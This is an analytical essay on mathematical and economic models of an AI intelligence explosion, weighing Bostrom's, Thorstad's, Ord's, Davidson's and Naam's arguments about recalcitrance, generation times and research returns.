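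To get an explosion from this rule, Bostrom had to say how both quantities change as the system improves. Let I be the system's intelligence relative to its starting level, so that I = 1 at the start. In his example, the effort has two sources. People outside the system contribute a constant amount, which can be set to 1, and the system contributes an amount equal to I. The two contributions are therefore equal at the start, but the system's grows. Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a system that is twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve further. Dividing effort by recalcitrance gives

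dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

Bostrom took the value of k from Moore's law combined with advances in software. Before the system contributes anything, only the outside effort counts and the equation is dI/dt = kI, which is exponential growth. He supposed a doubling every 18 months at this stage, so k is ln 2 per 18 months, or about 0.039 per month. With both sources of effort, the solution is

I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

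where t is in months. This is where the figures that Thorstad cites come from, a doubling after 7.5 months and infinity at 18. After 17 months I is still only about 25, but at 18 the right-hand side equals 1, which the left-hand side can approach only as I goes to infinity. In terms of the exponent, growth has m = 1 while people do all the work and approaches m = 2 as the system's own effort takes over.

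The assumption about recalcitrance does most of the work. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, compares cases in which recalcitrance stays constant and in which it rises with intelligence. If it is constant, growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear and there is no explosion. Benthall thinks a rise is plausible, because a system might make the easy improvements first. With Bostrom's other numbers unchanged and the same initial pace in each case, the results are:

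| Recalcitrance | Intelligence doubles after | Intelligence is a thousand times higher after |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

Bostrom chose the first row based on past progress. If capability has been doubling every 18 months under constant effort, then the same effort has been producing ever larger gains, and recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. Thorstad rejects both parts of this premise. The effort was not constant, since keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The doubling was also in hardware capacity, which is not the same as machine intelligence.

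The point about effort weakens the argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The eighteen-fold rise in effort was far smaller, so the effort needed to add one more transistor still fell sharply. If a machine's contribution to research grew in proportion to its transistor count, these figures would lower the final exponent in Bostrom's rule only from 2 to about 1.8.

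Thorstad's point about intelligence is more serious. If each doubling of the transistor count adds the same amount of intelligence, adding that amount took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so recalcitrance rose instead of falling. The same history supports either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on the scale used for intelligence, which, as Benthall notes, Bostrom never specifies.

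Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, a new human-level system might be given far more hardware or a huge library to read. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are likely but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued that developers would probably have used up these easy gains on the way to human level. That has largely turned out to be right, since companies were training models on much of the public internet, with vast amounts of hardware, well before those models could do a researcher's job.

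### What A measures

Thorstad questions whether intelligence grows in proportion to computing power, citing evidence from five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Neil Thompson and colleagues found in a 2022 survey that computing power had grown exponentially in all five, while performance had improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, Thorstad writes, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He asks anyone who accepts that figure to explain what sort of intelligence it refers to, and why more of it should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI. If intelligence instead lags behind hardware as performance did in the five fields, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster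 than exponentially.

Ord replies to claims of this kind, though he does not name Thorstad. Researchers measure strength at chess and Go with Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of a hundred to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Whether progress in chess has been linear or exponential depends on which measure a researcher plots, the rating or the odds.

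Weather forecasting may be similar. Small errors in a forecast grow roughly exponentially, so each extra day of useful forecasting requires initial measurements that are more accurate by a constant factor. A steady gain of one day per decade therefore requires accuracy to improve exponentially.

Ord's reply removes the apparent evidence that intelligence grows slowly, but it does not show that intelligence grows quickly, because the odds of winning at chess are no better a measure of intelligence than Elo points are. The relevant scale for the growth equation measures how much a system contributes to AI research. Thorstad is right that supporters who talk about intelligence rarely provide such a scale.

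Models that track software efficiency largely avoid this problem, but Ord points out that they describe an efficiency explosion, or more precisely an explosion in the supply of labour. He considers it a lower bound, since developers could also use that labour to make the systems more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix. Nobody has yet modelled the growth of intelligence itself in a comparable way. The strong singularity claim is about systems far more capable than any human, and a very large number of human-level systems might or might not be able to build them.

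Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, explains how thinking can get faster without becoming more intelligent. If a computer simulated a world and everyone in it, and the whole simulation then ran a thousand times faster, its inhabitants would notice no change and would be no more intelligent. But to people outside, they would be doing a thousand years of thinking in every calendar year. An explosion in efficiency could therefore transform the pace of research even if no individual system became better at thinking.

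The choice of scale matters less when asking whether growth diverges, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. Let B be the logarithm of A. If A grows exponentially, B grows linearly, so the same progress can look fast or slow. But if A diverges, B must diverge at the same date, because the logarithm of A rises without limit as A does. In the earlier example with m = 1.5, both diverge at time 2. Ord shows that this holds for any two measures that are similar in his sense, meaning that neither can grow without bound unless the other does. However, taking the logarithm can turn super-exponential growth that doesn't diverge into something slower.

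This settles less than it might seem to, because no one expects a real process to reach infinity. Suppose A starts at 1 and stops growing after a millionfold gain. Its natural logarithm has then risen from 0 to about 14. An observer who thinks the logarithm is the true measure of intelligence will see an increase of 14 units, and whether that is enough to cause a break in human history depends on what one unit can do. The two observers would therefore still disagree about any explosion that could actually happen.

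The agreement fails completely if one measure has a maximum. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill, I, rises at a constant rate from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, in one unit of time. There is no explosion on this scale. But if skill is measured as 1/(1 − I), the score is 10 when I is 0.9 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and it goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.998.

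Hutter and Shane Legg have also proposed a general measure of intelligence, from 0 to 1, based on how well a system achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Hutter does not conclude that an intelligence explosion is impossible, even though the scale's upper limit seems to imply it, because a tiny advantage near the top could still decide which system prevails, much as a split second can decide a race. He also doubts that humans are already close to the maximum, although he cannot rule it out.

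A popular measure of AI progress has the same weakness as the rescaled chess score. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Ord compares this to the mean time between failures that engineers use for machines. A machine that fails on average once in 10 hours completes a one-hour job about 90% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 hours completes it about 99.9% of the time. If the time between failures becomes infinite, the success rate only rises to 100%, which is ordinary for a reliable machine.

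A diverging time horizon would likewise mean that a model never failed at the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, however long they were. Such a model would be enormously useful, but it might still be poor at things the tests do not cover, such as learning continually from experience or coming up with original ideas. Another system might also solve much harder problems with far less computing power. Ord also doubts that a longer time horizon would speed up the feedback loop much, since it measures how long a system can keep going rather than how fast it works.

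He raises a similar doubt about efficiency. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Even with unlimited efficiency, AI might become superb at these problems but level off wherever nobody can reliably score the answers. A could then go to infinity in the growth equation while AI systems remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

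## How short each round of improvement can get

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, researchers have to turn a discovery into a working system before it can help with the next discovery. This delay limits how explosive the process can be, and the limit depends on how far AI can shorten the delay.

### The speed explosion

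One argument that the rounds would get shorter relies only on AI researchers getting faster, even if they never become more intelligent. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years, and that AI takes over the research behind each doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, so computers would become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

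This is Ord's simplified version of a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. The original, which Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out in two equations, is slower:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including artificial members, relative to the human community, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is annual spending on artificial computer scientists. In the first equation, the same spending adds more artificial computer scientists as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set the constant a so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, as it was doing at the time.

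In Solomonoff's equations, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date with any positive level of spending. This takes 4.62 years if each year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending, and 21.51 years with a hundredth. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and forecast that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

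Both versions assume that each doubling takes the same amount of research. The history of Moore's law suggests that each one takes somewhat more than the last. The eighteen-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014 works out to about 14% more research for each two-year doubling. If that continued, the rounds would take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, adding up to about 4.7 years instead of four.

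A more serious problem is that faster thinking does not make everything else faster. Engineers also have to manufacture the new chips, and Ord points out practical limits on how quickly they can do so, especially when the method is new.

The roboticist Hans Moravec investigated how weak the speed-up could be while still driving growth to infinity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, first assumed that computing power grows exponentially with the world's knowledge, then weakened the assumption. To his surprise, growth still reached infinity if computing power rose only as the square of knowledge. If it rose in direct proportion, growth was only exponential. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then found cases between these two that never reach infinity, much like Ord's A log A example.

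The same boundary applies to rounds. Suppose the first round takes two years and the machines in round n are n times as fast as the first ones. The rounds then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit. If the machines are n² times as fast, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. For the total to be finite, speed must grow slightly faster than n. A speed of n log n is still too slow, but n(log n)² is enough.

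Progress could still be fast below this line. If the machines in round n are only n times as fast as at the start, the first million rounds take about 29 years and end with machines a million times as fast.

### Why shorter rounds are needed for infinity

Ord compares AI improving AI to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. Most people can't notice steps that short, and a continuous equation describes the rise well. A round of AI improvement can take months or years, so a continuous equation for it may be badly misleading.

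He calls the duration of one full round the generation time. Suppose it is always one year, and that each round increases capability by the square of its current value. If capability starts at 1, it is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. It is above three million after five years and above ten trillion after six. The continuous equation with an exponent of 2 reaches infinity after one year, when capability in this example has only doubled.

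Growth in this example is far faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each round adds a finite amount. This holds however large the gains per round become. It also holds if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, because growth is then no faster than if every round had that length.

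Infinity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero, and they must shrink quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many stages. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds. His theorem states that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

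- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- Capability grows without bound as the number of rounds increases.

If the sum of the rounds' lengths is infinite, only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date, so capability is still finite. If capability has an upper bound, infinitely many rounds cannot take it past that bound. If the sum is finite and capability has no upper bound, all the rounds finish by the date given by the sum, and capability passes every finite level before then.

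Two of Ord's examples show that exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to capability. The first process never reaches infinite capability because its generation times add up to infinity. The second does because its generation times have a finite sum.

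The theorem is a poor guide to practical importance, because anyone living through the first process would have far more reason to call it an explosion than anyone living through the second. If both start at 1, each has completed four rounds after about 2.1 units of time. Capability in the first is then a number with 620 digits, while in the second it is about 3. The second process is still at about 226 at time 90 and reaches infinity at about 100.6.

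Ord's theorem undermines forecasts that take a date from a continuous equation and assume that progress will become arbitrarily fast as the date approaches. It does not refute the strong singularity claim, because that claim does not require infinity. The theorem also shows that growth can be super-exponential without rounds getting shorter, as long as the gain per round keeps rising.

Doubling time, a more common measure, does not always distinguish shorter rounds from larger gains per round. A round that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If rounds have a fixed length and their gains keep growing, the doubling time falls towards zero, but capability never becomes infinite.

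### What happens at the minimum length

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose that each round doubles capability and that the first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the rounds kept halving in length, capability would reach infinity after 48 months. If instead no round can take less than a month, capability is 32 times its starting value after 46.5 months and then doubles every month, or 4,096-fold a year. There is no singularity, but capability passes 100,000 times its starting value within the next year.

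The length of the minimum makes a large difference:

| Shortest possible round | Thousandfold gain after | Millionfold gain after |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
| 1 month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 3 months | 5.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 12 months | 11 years | 21 years |
| 24 months (no speed-up) | 20 years | 40 years |

If each round of improvement takes at least a month, a thousandfold gain arrives nearly as soon as the singular model predicts. With a one-year minimum, the same feedback loop takes more than a decade to produce that gain, which gives people time to respond.

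How short a round can get depends on which part of AI development it improves. Ord's examples range from seconds to decades. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and manage its work, in seconds. Designing a better way to train models takes months. Finding a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades.

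The fastest loops are not necessarily the most powerful. A system that keeps rewriting its scaffold may make some useful improvements, but Ord expects these to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Further progress would then require a slower loop.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how long the main loops take. Training a leading model takes about three months. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making enough of the chips to matter takes many months. At the rate Nvidia's sales grew in the years before the paper, producing as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. Building new chip factories takes years. These delays might shrink during an explosion, for instance if AI found quicker ways to build factories.

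If rounds have a minimum length and each adds a constant percentage to capability, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, human research produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, the rounds shorten towards machine timescales and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually capability levels off near some ceiling. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would be linear once the rounds reached their minimum length.

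On this account, a hyperbola could fit the data well while the rounds were getting shorter, then fail once they stopped getting shorter. The fast exponential phase that followed might still be enough for the strong claim to hold, depending on how fast it was and how long it lasted.

More computing power or more researchers would not necessarily overcome a minimum length for each round. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI development with a delay before each improvement helps to produce the next. His reproduction number, R, plays the same role as the returns ratio r. When R is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from one cycle to the next. However much research a company does, the growth rate of this effect cannot exceed ln R divided by the delay. If R is 2 and the delay is a year, the effect can at most double each year. Cutting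 the delay to three months raises the maximum to sixteenfold a year.

### Retraining from scratch

Training is probably the delay that matters most for AI software. To get the full benefit of a better training method, developers usually have to train a new model from scratch, which takes months for a leading model. Forethought's report on automated AI research listed training time as one of two major obstacles to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

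Tom Davidson examined the problem in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note. He started from an estimate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. He thought it could take anywhere from two doublings to more than ten.

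If each generation also needs a new training run, doubling the overall pace requires halving the length of that run too. Developers can do this by giving up one doubling of capability. When training becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally capable model with half the computing power instead of training a better one. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the growth equation, this lowers the exponent from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above 1.

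Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one software doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the number needed to two, and acceleration would take twice as long.

Davidson also built a simple simulation of what happens after AI takes over the research. It starts with software progress about ten times as fast as in 2025, and half of the computing power goes to retraining. The table gives the number of months until capability reaches infinity in the model:

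| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With 100-day training runs, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long in the simulation, compared with 20% longer in the earlier calculation. The simulation gives a larger slowdown because it assumes that runs are still long at full automation, when progress is already very fast. The earlier calculation assumes that automation is gradual and that developers shorten their runs along the way. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle to a sudden explosion than to a gradual one.

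The simulation reaches infinity even with retraining because it assumes that each additional training calculation immediately makes the AI workforce more productive. If training runs have a minimum length, Ord's theorem rules out reaching infinity. Davidson's calculation also assumes that developers can keep shortening training by spreading it across more chips. If they cannot, he says, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

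On his central estimate, the rounds shorten fairly slowly, halving in length once for every six software doublings. Reducing a three-month run to a month would take nine or ten doublings, a gain of several hundredfold. Reducing it to a day would take about 39, a gain of roughly 500 billion. A minimum run length of two or three months would therefore affect such an explosion almost immediately, while a minimum of a day would hardly affect its early part.

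The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from data on 38 leading language models, that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Developers had been using efficiency gains, along with more chips and more time, to build better models rather than to shorten training.

They would not necessarily keep doing so during an explosion. Epoch AI also calculated that runs longer than 8.6 months are wasteful, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they doubled in efficiency every month, roughly the rate assumed in Davidson's simulation, the same reasoning would give a limit of about six weeks. Faster progress would thus give developers a reason to shorten their runs, although it would not remove any technical minimum.

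Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Davidson left these gains out of his simulation, but they can be large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discussed data that OpenAI released on its own models. He noted that the company's pretraining, the initial and most general stage of training, had improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining has since improved rapidly again, so it remains an important source of progress, but capability can rise a long way between major pretraining advances.

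Release dates are a poor guide to the generation time, which is how long it takes for an improvement in one model to speed up work on its successor. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models includes six released between August 2025 and March 2026, mostly one or two months apart. But they came from two companies whose development cycles overlapped, and a model released in February did not necessarily help develop one released in March. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training on problems with checkable answers.

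## Whether AI researchers outpace harder problems

Shorter rounds of research help only if each round still achieves something. Once AI does the research, every gain in efficiency allows more AI researchers to run, but the remaining problems are harder. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is larger.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain this with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. If the number of papers needed grows by only 50%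 each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months.

Research gets harder in both versions. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down if each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the work then grows as fast as the workforce. The returns ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. It is about 0.63 in the slowing version and about 1.7 in the accelerating one.

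### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Moore's law is one of their main examples. Chips kept improving at about the same percentage rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put far more labour and money into research. By 2014, each unit of research effort contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as it had in 1971.

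This result is one of Thorstad's main arguments against the singularity. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. He also cites drug development, where US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In farming, rich countries' spending on research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

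Thorstad accepts that machines would be much better than human researchers at mastering the ever larger body of knowledge needed to add to a field. But he argues that new ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking, and that even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad is right that AI researchers would face this problem, and the growth models include it. His point about compounding is weaker, because the workforce compounds too. In the accelerating version of Eth and Davidson's example, after twenty doublings, the next doubling takes about 3,300 times as many papers as the first, but by then the hardware can run about a million times as many researchers.

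The chip figures also give a rough estimate of r. At one doubling every two years, transistors per chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings, so r was about 5. Forethought reports similar estimates from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that they may be somewhat high. Chips are the standard example of falling research productivity, yet the returns to chip research were well above the threshold for acceleration.

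The drug figures are harder to convert into r, because it is unclear what would count as doubling the quality of medicine. But the figures do show that some fields slow down much more severely than chip design did. A supporter of the singularity argument therefore needs evidence about AI software itself.

Productivity can also fall in one line of research without falling overall. The Effective Altruism Forum post *second wave endogenous growth models and automation* discusses a rival school of growth theory, in which firms that find a product too hard to improve replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. The post describes the Jones-style model as compelling but raises the concern that people who study AI and the long-term future rely on it too heavily. OpenAI may have made such a switch when most of its progress came from later stages of training and longer reasoning while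 pretraining barely improved. One switch doesn't show that a new line of research will always be available when an old one runs out.

### Estimating r for AI software

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because the definition doesn't depend on who supplies the effort. They measure how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls. They also measure how quickly research effort grows, usually by counting researchers in the field. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a rough value for r.

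Epoch AI made a more sophisticated version of this calculation for image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also reports Epoch AI's central estimates for four other fields. The table shows what each would mean if AI did all the research, the first doubling took one month and r stayed constant:

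| Field | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Thousandfold gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 | 6% shorter | 7.7 months |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter | 4.8 months |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 23% shorter | 4.0 months |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | 39% shorter | 2.5 months |

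Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI. They also mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI in which r for language models was at least as high.

Eth and Davidson get a much higher figure, about 4, for computer algorithms in general. The median algorithm in one survey became 28% more efficient each year on large datasets, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They rightly put little weight on this estimate. Most programmers don't work on improving these algorithms, and nearly half the types of algorithm in the survey hardly improved.

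Even the estimate for image recognition is sensitive to the data. An earlier OpenAI study found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, instead of every nine. If research effort grew at the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimate, the slower figure would reduce r from 1.4 to about 0.8, below the threshold. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort, since the average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew.

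A further problem is that Epoch AI's estimate concerns the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers a data centre can run depends on how much computing power each one uses once trained. The two kinds of efficiency often improve together.

Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates of r for omitted factors. Fine-tuning and better tools multiply the gains from better training, which might double r, and new capabilities might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess for r is between about 1 and 4. They then lower it to between about 0.5 and 2 because past software progress relied on a growing supply of chips. More chips allowed more experiments, and each increase in scale let researchers find easy improvements they couldn't have looked for before. Those improvements would no longer appear if the supply of chips were fixed.

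Each of these adjustments is roughly a factor of two and relies mainly on judgement. Halving the estimate of 1.4 would take it below 1, so the judgements matter at least as much as the measurements.

The final range also allows very different speeds of progress. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes 3.3 months when r is 2 and 85 years when r is 0.5. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is at least fairly likely if people do nothing to prevent it, but that nobody can be confident either way. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues also judge that such a process is more likely to accelerate than not.

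The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because Eth and Davidson also assume that ideas get harder to find, and r can still be above 1.

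### How fast and how far

The returns ratio describes how the pace of progress changes after AI takes over the research, but the initial pace depends mainly on the number of AI researchers. Forethought expects that a company able to train the first such system could soon run millions of copies. Software efficiency might then double every one or two months, compared with about every six months in Forethought's estimate for the years before 2025.

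The first automated researchers could also require a lot of computing time. If an AI system needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this requirement to fall as the software improves, so it would delay the initial jump in research effort more than prevent it.

They calculate what would happen if the first doubling took a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making software about 30 times as efficient in just under a year. They say this is very roughly comparable to the annual improvement in leading AI systems at the time of writing, including gains from more and better chips. Progress would then slow considerably. With an r of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and software efficiency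 in the model would reach infinity in less than three months.

These calculations begin when AI has taken over all the research. Ord notes that Davidson and Tom Houlden have also modelled a mix of human and AI labour in which the AI share rises as the software becomes more efficient. A gradual handover would spread the initial jump over a longer period. By the time AI did all the research, researchers would also have found some of the improvements that the simpler calculations count as part of the explosion.

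The size of an explosion depends on how long r stays above 1. Eventually r must fall to zero, because there is some limit to what software can do with a fixed amount of hardware. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that this limit is only slightly above what the first human-level systems can do. They point out that humans are probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. They also expect training the first AI systems capable of automating research to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while a person grows up.

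The brain is an existing example of more efficient learning, but the comparison probably overstates the room for improvement, since evolution gave the brain a great deal of structure before birth and the comparison leaves out the resources that process used. Eth and Davidson also argue that an explosion is more likely if automation arrives early, because researchers will have used up fewer of the possible improvements by then.

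### Feedback between sectors

Chips and the wider economy could also reinforce the software loop. The podcast notes for *Will AI transform economic growth?* (Phillips and Korinek, 2026) describe three loops that strengthen one another: better software, better hardware and general technological progress. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve both software and chips. A richer economy can afford more of both.

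Weak feedback loops can add up. If a 10% improvement in software led to a further 8% improvement through software research alone, each round of gains would be smaller than the last. But if the original improvement also led to better chips and higher income, and these added another 3%, the total would be 11% and the gains would grow. These percentages are only illustrative, and the chip loop would take longer.

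Davidson, Halperin and colleagues made this idea precise in their working paper on linked research sectors. In a simple version of their model, three things determine whether growth becomes explosive:

- the share of income that currently goes to workers;
- how quickly returns to research diminish in technology sectors such as AI software and chips;
- the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector.

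In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain the condition in terms of money. Growth is explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Society can use the extra output to buy more chips, which run more AI workers, who produce still more output and research. Ordinary machines don't create this loop on their own, because the number of people available to work with them doesn't grow in the same way.

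The model takes its estimates of how strongly returns diminish from Bloom and colleagues and from a study of language models. Davidson and colleagues thus calibrate their case for explosive growth with the same research that Thorstad cites against the singularity. Both accept that chip research has become less productive, but Davidson and colleagues also find that returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other sectors. In their model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production.

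The calculated threshold for explosive growth is surprisingly low, at 13% of tasks if AI takes over the same share in every sector. The effect rises steeply near the threshold, since at 8% of tasks AI would only double the economy's long-run growth rate.

The low threshold depends heavily on how the model combines tasks. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the contributions of different tasks together. With this function, if AI does 13% of a laboratory's tasks and people do the rest, a million times as much AI labour raises output about sixfold, even if people do no more than before. If the human tasks instead take 87% of the time and nobody can skip or shorten them, even infinitely fast AI raises output by only about 15%.

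The simulation in which growth diverged within six years, with all software research and 5% of other work automated, also leaves out such bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues warn that growth only just above the threshold could take many decades to diverge.

Supporters of the singularity argument accept that bottlenecks matter in practice. In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, for example, adding AI workers helps less and less because the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress, so the boost to growth fades. Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth can still occur if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Supporters therefore need evidence about how quickly AI will take over the remaining human tasks, as well as how many tasks it can already do.

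### Naam's estimate

In September 2026 the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He called the estimate tentative, said it was based on the best available data, and acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

One of Naam's main pieces of evidence in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* is OpenAI's data on its own research. By his summary, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, so token use roughly measures how much work the AI systems did. If experiments rise as a constant power of token use, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling token use increases the number of experiments by only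 about 7%.

Combining this exponent with the earlier estimates of r gives a gap of the size that Naam reports. With r at 1.4, one doubling of research effort produces 1.4 doublings of software efficiency. But if experiments are the right measure of effort, doubling the AI workforce produces only about a tenth of a doubling in effort, and therefore about 0.14 doublings of efficiency. The loop needs one full doubling of efficiency to sustain itself, so it is about seven times too weak. It would be about five times too weak with an r of 2, and about ten times with an r of 1. This is a reconstruction from two published figures, and Naam's own calibration may combine the evidence differently.

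In this reconstruction, the two sides disagree about how much additional AI labour adds to research. Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. The working paper behind GovAI's analysis goes further and assumes that doubling the research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam rejects both assumptions because he thinks additional AI labour adds little. He could therefore accept every estimate of r from human research and still expect AI progress to slow down.

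OpenAI's figures are an uncertain guide to fully automated research because people there still chose and supervised much of the work. Giving each of them more AI assistance could bring small gains even if an independent AI researcher would be very productive. In a Cobb–Douglas model, one would expect an exponent of 0.1 if AI did a tenth of the tasks and people did the rest. The exponent would rise as AI took over more tasks, and would reach 1 at full automation.

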